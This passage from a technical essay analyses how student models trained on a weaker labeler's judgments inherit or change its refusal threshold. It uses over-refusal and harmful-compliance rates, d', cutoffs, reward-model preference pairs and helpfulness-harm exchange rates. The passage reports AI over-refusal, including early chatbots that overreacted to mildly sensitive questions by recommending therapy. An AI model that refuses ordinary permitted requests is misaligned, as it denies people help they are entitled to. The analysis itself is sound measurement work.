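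The choice between the two depends on how much worse a developer considers a harmful answer than a needless refusal. If 1% of requests are harmful, the refusal vector is better only if the developer considers a harmful answer at least about 170 times as bad.

Comparing OPIUM with a random mixture is a stricter test than comparing it with the base model. Using the refusal vector on a random 27% of requests and the base model on the rest would match OPIUM's 27.5% harmful compliance, but over-refusal would be 48.6%, almost ten points higher than OPIUM's 38.7%.

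The refusal vector might do better than that mixture at a lower strength, but Aravindan and colleagues tested only one strength in this experiment. If the vector's d' stayed at 0.78, it would refuse 42.7% of harmless prompts at the same rate of harmful compliance, and OPIUM's advantage would shrink to four points.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are much less impressive.

| Setting | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
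|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3% | 25.3% |
| Refusal vector | 61.0% | 15.3% |
| OPIUM | 59.0% | 20.3% |
| Even mixture of base model and refusal vector | 58.7% | 20.3% |

None of the three measured settings dominates another. The mixture, whose results are calculated rather than measured, matches OPIUM on harmful compliance and has slightly lower over-refusal. On this model, OPIUM did no better than flipping a coin for each request to decide whether to apply the ordinary refusal vector.

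Even the Qwen result is fragile. OPIUM beats the base model by only 16 of 318 harmless prompts and 16 of 320 harmful ones. The gain on harmless prompts also depends on counting partial answers as refusals. If they don't count, over-refusal with the refusal vector falls from 61.6% to 11.6%, and OPIUM no longer dominates the base model. The d' values are then 2.13 for the base model, 2.27 for the refusal vector and 2.18 for OPIUM, which are close enough for all three settings to lie on a single curve. So whether OPIUM improved the trade-off or only shifted it depends on whether a partial answer is good enough for the person who asked.

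### Comparing models at a fixed rate

When neither of two models dominates the other, experimenters can hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. Fixing a limit on harmful compliance often makes sense, because developers may have a maximum risk they will accept. For each model, experimenters then choose the setting that meets the limit with the fewest needless refusals. Provost and Fawcett describe the same procedure with the two error rates swapped, limiting false alarms and maximizing the hit rate.

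For example, the mixed student from earlier refuses 30% of harmless requests and helps with 10% of harmful ones. Its labeler would have to refuse 34.4% of harmless requests to bring harmful compliance down to 10%, so the student's over-refusal is 4.4 points lower. In the earlier comparison, at 30% over-refusal, the student's harmful compliance was 2.3 points lower. Both numbers describe the same small difference in d', so a report should state which rate it held fixed.

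Experimenters should choose each model's setting on one set of requests and measure its error rates on another. Otherwise, they will tend to pick settings that met the limit partly by luck. If no available setting meets the limit exactly, they can interpolate linearly between the error rates of the nearest settings on either side, since randomly choosing between those two settings for each request could achieve the interpolated rates on average.

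If two frontiers cross, which one is better depends on the limit. The table compares the earlier labeler and student with crossing curves (slopes 1 and 0.6) at several limits.

| Limit on harmful compliance | Labeler's over-refusal rate | Student's over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 45.7% |
| 5% | 48.5% | 69.0% |

The area under the curve is 0.88 for both models, so reporting only the area would hide the difference between them. Provost and Fawcett argue that one classifier can be called better overall only if it clearly dominates over the whole range. When curves cross, they recommend keeping every classifier that contributes to the combined hull and choosing among them once the costs are known.

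The point where the curves cross is the important result for a study of what the student learned. A student that improves only at lax settings may have learned to recognize harmless requests that look alarming, but become worse at spotting well-disguised harmful ones.

### Why the labeler needs a sweep too

If experimenters sweep only the student, their verdict on it can depend on a part of the labeler's curve that they haven't measured, as it did for the mixed student. They need both curves to compare the models under a limit that neither normally meets.

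Sweeping only the student can also credit it with gains that come from the sweep method. Suppose a Qwen2.5-7B student had copied its labeler's rates exactly, at 43.7% over-refusal and 32.5% harmful compliance. If the experimenters then applied OPIUM to the student alone, the student would dominate its labeler, even though training on the labels had not improved on the labeler's rates. Comparing the student under the best of eight system prompts with the labeler under one prompt would be unfair for the same reason.

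The two sweeps should use the same method, but their numerical settings don't have to match. Joad and colleagues' main results used steering strengths of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, and at those strengths nearly all the directions made all three models refuse almost everything. If the labeler and student come from different model families, using one strength for both could leave the labeler almost unchanged and make the student refuse every request.

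In many weak-to-strong experiments the labeler is a classifier that already produces probabilities, so sweeping its threshold takes no extra runs. A human labeler who only marks each request "refuse" or "answer" provides a single operating point. Experimenters can get several by asking the person to rate how harmful each request seems, but they have to ask before they collect the labels.

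## How training on weak labels can produce each outcome

A student trained only to predict its labeler's answers can copy, shift or improve the labeler's trade-off. The result depends on which of the labeler's mistakes the student can predict, what mix of requests it trains on, and how experimenters turn its predictions into refusals.

### What a student learns from inconsistent labels

Experimenters usually train classifiers with *cross-entropy*, a penalty equal to the negative natural log of the probability the student gave the labeler's answer. If the student gives refusal a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the labeler refused and 2.30 when it didn't.

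Suppose the labeler refuses 60% of a group of similar requests, and nothing in the requests helps the student predict which ones. If the student gives refusal the same probability p for all of them, its average penalty is:

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest where 0.6 ÷ p = 0.4 ÷ (1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The same calculation works for any other share. With enough data, the student's probability for a group of requests it can't tell apart is the share of that group that the labeler refused. This probability predicts the labeler's behavior and doesn't directly measure whether the requests are harmful.

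The result changes slightly when the labels are probabilities, as they were on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues. The student then learns the labeler's average probability. For example, a labeler might give every request in a group a 0.6 probability of deserving refusal. If it refuses whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, it refuses them all. A student trained on its yes-or-no labels would learn a probability of 1, while a student trained on its probabilities would learn 0.6. Experimenters could still get the second student to answer these requests by raising its cutoff to 0.7.

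### One student, several operating points

In this invented example, the labeler is somewhat inconsistent and the student can recognize four types of request.

| Type of request | Share of its kind | Labeler refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 75% of harmless requests | 5% |
| Borderline harmless | 25% of harmless requests | 60% |
| Clearly harmful | 80% of harmful requests | 95% |
| Subtly harmful | 20% of harmful requests | 30% |

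The labeler's over-refusal rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60% = 18.75%. The labeler refuses 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82% of harmful requests, so its harmful compliance rate is 18%.

The student learns the four percentages in the last column. Its operating point then depends on what the experimenters do with them.

| How the student decides | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
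| Samples from its learned probabilities | 18.75% | 18% |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Refuses above a cutoff of 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| Refuses above a cutoff of 0.7 | 0% | 20% |
| Refuses above a cutoff of 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Uses 0.2 for 75% of requests and 0.7 for the rest | 18.75% | 5% |

If the student samples its responses, it refuses each borderline harmless request with 60% probability. It reproduces both of the labeler's error rates but not the individual mistakes, which it can't predict. Kappa, the measure of shared mistakes beyond chance, would still be 0.37 on harmless requests and 0.46 on harmful ones, because both models make most of their mistakes on the borderline and subtle requests. A moderate kappa therefore doesn't show that a student has learned its labeler's particular mistakes.

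When the student always picks the likelier answer, the 60% refusal rate becomes 100% and the 30% rate becomes 0%. At a cutoff of 0.5, the student has higher rates of both errors than its labeler. Its d' is 1.52 and the labeler's is 1.80, so anyone who measured only this point would conclude that the student was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Results at other cutoffs show that this conclusion is wrong. By choosing at random between cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.7, the student can match the labeler's over-refusal rate of 18.75% while helping with only 5% of harmful requests. The student has therefore improved the trade-off, although this isn't visible at the standard cutoff.

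The student improves on the labeler by averaging out its occasional refusals of clearly harmless requests, which follow no pattern the student can find. The student gives clearly harmless requests a refusal probability of 0.05, so it answers them all at any sensible cutoff. But the labeler also refuses borderline harmless requests twice as often as subtly harmful ones. The student learns this ordering, so any cutoff that makes it refuse the subtly harmful requests also makes it refuse the borderline harmless ones.

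Measuring the student's agreement with its labeler won't reveal the problem with the 0.5 cutoff, because taking the more likely answer always gives the highest expected agreement. At that cutoff, the student agrees with the labeler on 86% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, compared with 81% and 84% when it samples. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy against weak labels on held-out examples. That is a reasonable rule when there are no gold labels, but a high score doesn't mean the student has kept the labeler's error rates.

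*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 60% becomes 69% and 5% becomes 0.3%. In the example, this temperature makes the student slightly better than its labeler on both errors, whereas a temperature of zero, which always picks the more likely answer, makes the student worse on both. A chatbot's refusal is many words long, so its error rates wouldn't follow this calculation exactly. But a student and labeler that sample at different temperatures could have different error rates even if they had learned identical probabilities.

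### How the mix of requests moves the threshold

As long as the student can recognize all four types of request, it learns the same probabilities whatever their mix in its training data. The mix does matter if the student can't tell borderline harmless requests from subtly harmful ones.

In training data with 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, 25 of the harmless requests are borderline and 20 of the harmful ones are subtle. The labeler refuses 15 of the borderline requests and 6 of the subtle ones, or 47% of the two groups combined. This is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the student answers all 45, which gives 0% over-refusal and 20% harmful compliance. If 90% of the training requests are harmless, the labeler refuses 58% of the combined group. The student then refuses them all, which gives 25% over-refusal and 0% harmful compliance.

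The student switches from one operating point to the other when about 62% of the training requests are harmless. The labeler treats each type of request the same way above and below that percentage. Both operating points lie on the same frontier, so changing the training mix shifted the student's threshold without changing how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless requests made the student more cautious because the labeler refuses so many of the borderline ones.

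A model can also change its threshold when told in its instructions how common each kind of case is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. He tested six models with only pretraining and later versions that also had *post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

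Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so its criterion could hardly move. Across all 72 comparisons, the average change was 1.19 in c and only 0.14 in d'. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, although 28 of them were too large to attribute to sampling error.

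Laubrock compared these shifts with those of an ideal observer, who would add the same amount to the log-odds of "AI" for every text:

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 2.77

The pretrained models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, much less than the ideal. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the ideal. This difference is partly because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depended on wording. For one post-trained Gemma model, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

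If refusals behave similarly, telling a labeler and its student that most requests will be harmful could move their thresholds by very different amounts, especially if only one of them has been through post-training. The result is weaker evidence that discrimination would stay the same, because many of the models were close to chance at recognizing AI-written texts and could not have got much worse.

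### Mistakes that the student can predict

The student in the four-group example improved because it couldn't predict the labeler's individual mistakes. Suppose instead that the labeler refuses borderline harmless requests exactly when they contain a violent word, and that 60% of them do. The student can learn this rule and give requests with a violent word a refusal probability near 1 and the rest a probability near 0.

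If all the labeler's other mistakes are equally predictable, the student will make the same mistakes whether it samples or uses a cutoff of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. Its error rates will therefore match the labeler's, at 18.75% and 18%. The student no longer has an advantage, even though the labeler's error rates are the same as before.

Burns and colleagues tested the importance of predictability on science questions, using simple linear classifiers trained on features from a language model. Each labeler used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce any labeler exactly. The students barely improved on these labelers. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the labelers, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

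They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a classifier that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the classifier's accuracy before the flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, much as the student in the four-group example did.

In another test, the prompt included the labeler's answer, which made it trivially easy to copy. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding the confidence term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, raised PGR to only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

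With ordinary weak labels, students seemed to learn the task first and the labeler's mistakes later. When the gap between labeler and student was large, accuracy on gold labels often peaked and started to fall well before the student finished its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling. These gains give a rough idea of how much the later imitation lowers PGR, but stopping at the peak isn't a usable method because finding it requires gold labels.

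Larger students copied fewer of their labelers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. This is encouraging, but it may not hold when the labelers are human, because human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's.

### How the confidence term sets a threshold

Besides raising PGR, the confidence term affects the student's threshold, which the accuracy figures don't show.

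With the term added, the student trains toward a mixture of the labeler's probability and its own answer:

target = (1 − α) × labeler's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is 1 if its probability is above a cutoff t, and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues reset t for each training batch so that exactly half of the examples were above it. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during the first fifth of training and then stayed there.

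Once α reaches 0.75, the refusal target is at least 0.75 for the half of the batch to which the student gives the highest refusal probabilities, and at most 0.25 for the other half, regardless of the labeler's labels. A student that fits these targets will refuse half of the requests at the usual cutoff of 0.5.

On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, refusing half of them makes the two error rates equal, so c is 0. Suppose a cautious labeler refuses 40% of harmless requests and helps with 7.6% of harmful ones, for a d' of 1.68 and a c of −0.59. A student with the same d' that refused half of all requests would refuse 20% of harmless requests and help with 20% of harmful ones. Training would have raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80% by shifting the threshold, without improving discrimination. Some of the term's benefit on a balanced test could therefore come from correcting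 a biased threshold.

That probably doesn't explain most of the improvement Burns and colleagues found. They report that choosing t this way made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few cases. They also found that the confidence term made students copy fewer of their labelers' mistakes, and in a few cases the students agreed with gold labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on.

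The half-and-half rule would be a poor choice for realistic refusal data. If only 10% of training requests are harmful, a student that refuses half of them all must refuse at least 44% of the harmless ones. Burns and colleagues note that for unbalanced data the proportion should come from the labeler's predictions. This is better, but it can still pass on the labeler's caution. The labeler in the four-group example would refuse about 25% of requests in this data. Even a student that perfectly distinguished harmful from harmless requests would have to refuse nearly 17% of the harmless ones to match that rate.

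### Which errors a linear student inherits

The theory by Li and Cai makes the distinction between copied and filtered errors exact for a restricted class of students. It covers models that learn a linear function of fixed features and train with squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and label. In the simplest case, the labeler's error splits into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. The student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second, a mechanism that Li and Cai credit to earlier work:

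student's error = error with gold labels + inherited part

The labeler's error is the part the student inherits plus the part it filters out, so the student improves on the labeler only if the filtered part is larger than the error it would make with gold labels. Suppose a labeler's squared error is 0.10 and a student trained on gold labels would have an error of 0.01. If the student filters out 0.08 of the labeler's error, its own error is 0.03 (0.02 inherited plus 0.01). If it filters out only 0.02, its error is 0.09.

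The four-group example fits this theory because squared error also leads the student to learn the share of each group that the labeler refused. Counting a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0, the labeler's squared error on a balanced test is 0.184. The student inherits 0.096 of this, nearly all from the borderline and subtle requests, and filters out the rest. If it were trained on gold labels, its error would be zero because it can tell the four groups apart.

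The student has therefore nearly halved the squared error, but at a cutoff of 0.5 its accuracy is 77.5%, lower than the labeler's 81.6%. A theorem that guarantees lower squared error doesn't guarantee lower error rates, because squared error measures how good the student's probabilities are, while error rates also depend on the cutoff.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't generally show whether a student has improved. They construct two situations in which the requests, the labeler's answers and the student's predictions are identical, but the correct answers differ. In one, the student's squared error is 1 unit higher than its labeler's, and in the other it is 3 units lower. Without some gold labels, knowing that a student is more or less willing to refuse than its labeler likewise isn't enough to tell whether it has improved.

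The theory leaves cross-entropy open, and ordinary fine-tuning of a language model isn't linear. All the experiments use synthetic data. The theory explains why students might inherit systematic errors and lose random ones, but it can't predict how much of a real labeler's caution a large language model will inherit.

### Learning a threshold without learning better judgment

Dong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training on another model's outputs can transfer a threshold almost by itself. In their test, FLIPACT, a model reads about a situation and judges whether using a certain tool would be wise. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but makes a dangerously wet one worse. Fixed rules give each question an evidence score from −3 to 3, based on how much the tool would improve or worsen the situation.

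Discrimination was measured as the slope of the curve showing how often a model answered "Yes" at each evidence score. The criterion was the score at which the curve crossed 50%, so a higher criterion meant the model was more reluctant to act.

The main experiment used four models. A copy of each was steered toward answering "Yes". The original model was then trained to match the steered copy's probabilities on 940 questions, and tested without steering on 940 others. A separate experiment trained the same four models on the correct answers, with 263 extra questions.

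| Model | Slope: before | Slope: steered copy | Slope: correct answers | Criterion: before | Criterion: steered copy | Criterion: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

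Training on the steered copy made all four models more likely to act, with no statistically significant change in slope. The change in criterion was clear for three models and just short of significance for Gemma. To check how closely the students followed their steered copies, Dong and colleagues looked at pairs of questions about the same tool in two situations with opposite correct answers. On these pairs, the students reproduced 88% to 104% of the steered copies' overall shift toward "Yes".

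A non-significant change doesn't prove that the slope stayed the same. A further test limited any change to 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for the other two models. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17 (standard error 0.10), so the model may have lost some discrimination.

The shift also appeared on six other tests, including some on planning. In all 23 combinations of model and test that could be scored, the model acted more readily after training. The area under the curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value wherever it could be measured. Accuracy rose by up to six points on tests where a model had started out too reluctant to act. Where a model had started out too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell or stayed about the same, with one drop of about ten points.

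In one of these results, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 on a test of whether a model has enough information to answer a question, while the area under its curve hardly changed. The curve's slope was 1.42, not the 1 that equal spread implies, so moving along the curve changed d'. Anyone relying on d' alone would have reported a large improvement in discrimination.

The students partly learned just to say "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording so that "No" meant acting, most of the FLIPACT shift changed direction. They also trained two of the models on copies whose only change was an added preference for "Yes", and compared these with the original students on two tests that had no "Yes" answer. The original students, which were trained on steered copies, shifted further on both tests, so they had learned more than a preference for the word. But for Qwen3-8B, the preference alone produced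 half to three quarters of the shift.

Training on the correct answers raised the slope for every model, by about 0.5 to 1.2, and moved the criterion close to zero. In a refusal experiment, the ceiling model trains on gold labels, so it might similarly end up with better discrimination and a different threshold from the labeler's.

These results make it plausible that a student could pick up its labeler's threshold from fairly few examples, but they don't show that it would after ordinary weak-to-strong training. Each student learned from a steered copy of itself, so there was no difference in ability and no unfamiliar pattern of mistakes to learn. The copies differed from the students mainly in their threshold, whereas a weaker labeler would also differ in discrimination. The task was also deciding when to use a tool, not when to refuse.

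Even correct labels can make a model worse at judging unfamiliar material. In a separate training experiment, Laubrock expanded a model's fine-tuning data with about 2,000 correct judgments of whether news articles were written by people or by AI. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Features that indicated AI writing in news articles apparently indicated human writing in chats.

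A student trained on one subject could make a similar mistake about harm when given questions about another. If it rated harmless medical questions as more dangerous than harmful ones, changing its cutoff would not correct the ranking.

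## Preference pairs and the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm

A student can also learn from *preference pairs*, in which the labeler sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Developers train reward models on these pairs, and much safety training depends on them. The label records which response is better but not whether the request deserved a refusal, so the trade-off takes a different form.

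### Why pairs don't reveal a threshold

A reward model gives each response a score. Bai and colleagues use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn two scores into the probability of preferring response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, the probability that A is preferred to B is 73%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves it at 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

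Suppose a developer uses a reward model as a filter and replaces any response that scores below 0 with a refusal. The labeler scores four responses 1.5, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.1, so the filter blocks two. A student scores every response 0.5 lower, at 1.0, −0.1, −0.7 and −1.6, so the filter blocks three. The student is more cautious, but all six pairs of responses have the same preference probabilities as before, so no test of pairwise accuracy, however large, could detect the change.

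More often, developers use the scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best chatbot under this penalty gives each response its starting probability times e^(score ÷ penalty weight), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect this chatbot either, because the constant cancels out in the rescaling.

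But the chatbot's refusal rate still depends on things that pairs don't measure, such as the starting model's refusal rate and the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model refuses a request 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the refusal one point higher than the answer. With the same reward model, and so the same accuracy, the trained chatbot would refuse 23% of the time at a penalty weight of 1 and 45% of the time at a weight of 0.5.

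Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in practice. Many of their early chatbots overreacted to even remotely sensitive questions, such as by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well on prompts meant to provoke harm, and it was easier to learn than being helpful. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which can make a chatbot less cautious without changing the reward model.

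### Pairs that contain a refusal

If a reward model adds a constant to the score of refusals only, the constant changes the score difference between a refusal and an answer. Pairs with one of each can therefore show whether the model leans toward refusing, but they don't measure how often a chatbot actually refuses.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness half of Bai and colleagues' data, the harmlessness half, or both. Their tests included pairs based on XSTest, in which the correct choice is sometimes the refusal and sometimes the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published average accuracies by treating each pair as a decision to refuse or answer.

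| Training data | Chose the refusal when it was right | Chose the refusal when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.64 | −1.90 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 1.44 | −0.36 |

The models trained on only one objective almost always made the same choice, whatever the request. Those trained on both distinguished between requests much better, and their threshold lay between those of the single-objective models.

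Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both objectives often do worse than specialized ones. Across their harmlessness tests, the mixed models averaged about 61% and the harmlessness-only models about 71%. But at least five of the eight groups of tests reward choosing a refusal, and only two reward choosing an answer, so the average favors a model that refuses everything. The mixed models may also have a real weakness, since on one set of dangerous requests they preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness-only models. That set has no harmless counterpart, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the threshold for refusing.

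The same study identified the neurons (individual units inside the network) most active on harmlessness data. Switching off the top 10% of them in the harmlessness-only models reduced how often the models correctly chose a refusal by 27.5 points and how often they wrongly chose one by 27.1 points. With the two kinds of XSTest pair weighted equally, accuracy stayed at 52%. These neurons seem to have strongly inclined the models toward refusal but done little to help them recognize when refusal was right.

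About half of the neurons linked to one objective were also linked to the other. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, much more than switching off the neurons specific to either objective. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from the two kinds of specialized model into the mixed ones, results tended to move in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but hardly showed this pattern on helpfulness tests. A reward model may therefore be unable to keep its assessments of helpfulness and harm fully separate, at least at the small sizes tested.

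### Measuring an exchange rate

Most pairs do not set a refusal against an answer, but they can still show how a model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose experimenters have gold scores for both qualities. They can model the labeler's or student's choices as follows:

log-odds of choosing A = b_h × (A's helpfulness − B's helpfulness) + b_s × (A's harmlessness − B's harmlessness)

The log-odds are the natural log of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The coefficients b_h and b_s measure how strongly each quality affects the choice. Their ratio, b_s ÷ b_h, is the *exchange rate*, the loss in helpfulness that one more unit of harmlessness offsets in the model's choices.

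The table compares three hypothetical models of preference. The labeler has coefficients of 1 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the sharper student has 2 for both, and the reweighted student has 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. In each row, the responses differ by one unit on each quality named.

| Type of pair | Choice counted | Labeler (1, 1) | Sharper student (2, 2) | Reweighted student (1, 2) |
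|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in helpfulness | More helpful | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Differ only in harmlessness | More harmless | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Objectives agree | Better on both | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Objectives conflict | More harmless | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The sharper student has better judgment than its labeler and the same exchange rate. The reweighted student trades two units of helpfulness for one of harmlessness, while the labeler trades one for one. The reweighted student is also more sensitive to harm, so it exceeds the labeler's 88% on pairs where the objectives agree. A student with coefficients of 2/3 on helpfulness and 4/3 on harmlessness would have the same exchange rate of 2 but only match the labeler on those pairs, and it would choose the more harmless response in 66% of conflicts.

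Ordinary accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose the objectives agree on half of the test pairs and conflict on the rest. If the gold label is the more harmless response, the labeler scores 69%, the sharper student 74% and the reweighted student 84%. If the gold label is the more helpful response, the scores are 69%, 74% and 61%. An experimenter who tested only harmlessness would choose the reweighted student, even though it is worse than the labeler at picking the more helpful response.

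Counting harmless choices in conflicting pairs isn't enough to show a shift in the exchange rate unless the conflicts are evenly matched. For example, if one response is two units more harmless and one unit less helpful, the labeler chooses it 73% of the time. A student that applies the same exchange rate more consistently chooses it 88% of the time, which makes the student look more cautious. Experimenters can find the rate by varying the sizes of the differences until the model chooses each response half of the time.

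If every difference is one unit, two measurements are enough to calculate b_s and b_h. The reweighted student's 95.3% on agreeing pairs corresponds to log-odds of 3, and its 73.1% on conflicting pairs to log-odds of 1. Then b_s is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, and b_h is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1. With 200 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the exchange rate would run from about 1.4 to 2.6. PKU-SafeRLHF records which response is better on each quality, so experimenters could apply this method to it by treating every difference as one unit, though real differences vary in size. The exchange rate also depends on the units of the gold scores, so comparing the labeler's rate with the student's is more informative than either rate alone.

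Experimenters should fit the coefficients to a reward model's choices, not its probabilities, because doubling every score makes the probabilities more extreme without changing how the model ranks any pair. A student counts as sharper only if it chooses correctly more often. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that scores in the mixed models were closer to zero even when the choice was still correct. A narrower spread of scores means smaller margins, but it doesn't necessarily mean worse choices.

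The model can include the refusal bonus as a third term, added when only A refuses and subtracted when only B does. Suppose an answer is one unit more helpful than a refusal and equally harmless. The labeler prefers the answer 73% of the time, but a student with the same two coefficients and a refusal bonus of 1 prefers it only 50% of the time. Leaving out the term could overstate the weight this student gives to harmlessness.

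A single exchange rate is also a simplification, because it implies that enough extra helpfulness could make up for any harm. Bai and colleagues observe that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. A model might reasonably accept a slightly rude joke for a more useful answer but refuse to help with a weapon however useful the answer would be. Estimating separate rates for mild and severe harm would show whether the model treats them differently.

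### What sweeps over preference weights measure

*Multi-objective alignment* trains models for several goals at once, often weighting the goals differently. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) changes the balance after training by adding or subtracting sets of parameter changes linked to each goal. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each balance. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) trains a model to rewrite other models' responses to suit the goals named in its prompt.

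| Study | What it measures | Sweep over weights | Judge | Weaker labeler's own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs and on harmlessness pairs | Yes, of data mix and training weight | Crowdworkers' labels | Not shown |
| Liang and colleagues | Average helpfulness and harmlessness scores | Yes, five settings per goal | Two preference models, GPT-4o, a toxicity detector and people | Not shown |
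| Chen and colleagues | Average helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and win rates | Yes, five weights | The same two preference models, and GPT-5.1 | Not shown |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Accuracy on benchmark pairs | No, only three training mixes | Benchmark labels | Not shown |
| Yang and colleagues | Win rates on each goal against the dataset's own responses | No | GPT-4 | Not shown |

*MetaAligner* uses "weak-to-strong" to mean turning a weak response into a stronger one. The study doesn't train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments.

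In the earliest of these sweeps, Bai and colleagues trained on 42,000 comparisons and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the harmlessness term in the training loss by up to 10. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

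They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Such a model can reward helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones, so it has less need to compromise between the two. This is encouraging for strong students, but all the models learned from people's labels, so the result compares large students with small ones, not with a weaker labeler.

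Chen and colleagues address conflicts during training, when a change that improves one objective makes the other worse. At each step, their method calculates a change that would improve each objective and combines the two using the chosen weights. It then adds a correction to protect the objective that would do worse, and limits each objective's part in that correction to its chosen weight. Without this limit, the correction could favor an objective the user considered unimportant.

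One of their small worked examples shows how much the training method can matter. It has two prompts on which the objectives always disagree, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The table gives the training penalties after 100 steps (lower is better).

| Method | Penalty on first objective (weight 0.05) | Penalty on second objective (weight 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| With unlimited correction | 1.77 | 0.19 |
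| With limited correction | 2.19 | 0.12 |

None of these results dominates another. The labels and weights were identical, so the difference in trade-off comes entirely from the training method. A student could likewise move away from its labeler's trade-off for reasons unrelated to the content of the labels.

### A weight is not an exchange rate

Two objectives with equal weights can still have unequal influence on a model, because their scores may have different scales. For Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues compared five methods whose average harmlessness scores ranged from −1.59 to 5.57, while helpfulness ranged only from 0.72 to 2.00. Their method scored 2.00 on helpfulness and 3.25 on harmlessness. Reward Soup, an older method that averages separately trained models, scored 1.81 and 5.57. With equal weights, Reward Soup has the higher total, 7.38 to 5.25. The newer method scores higher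 only if one point of helpfulness is worth more than about 12 points of harmlessness.

Neither method dominates the other, and human rankings gave the same result. People preferred the newer method's responses to its rivals' 77.5% of the time for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness, compared with 38.4% and 58.6% for Reward Soup.

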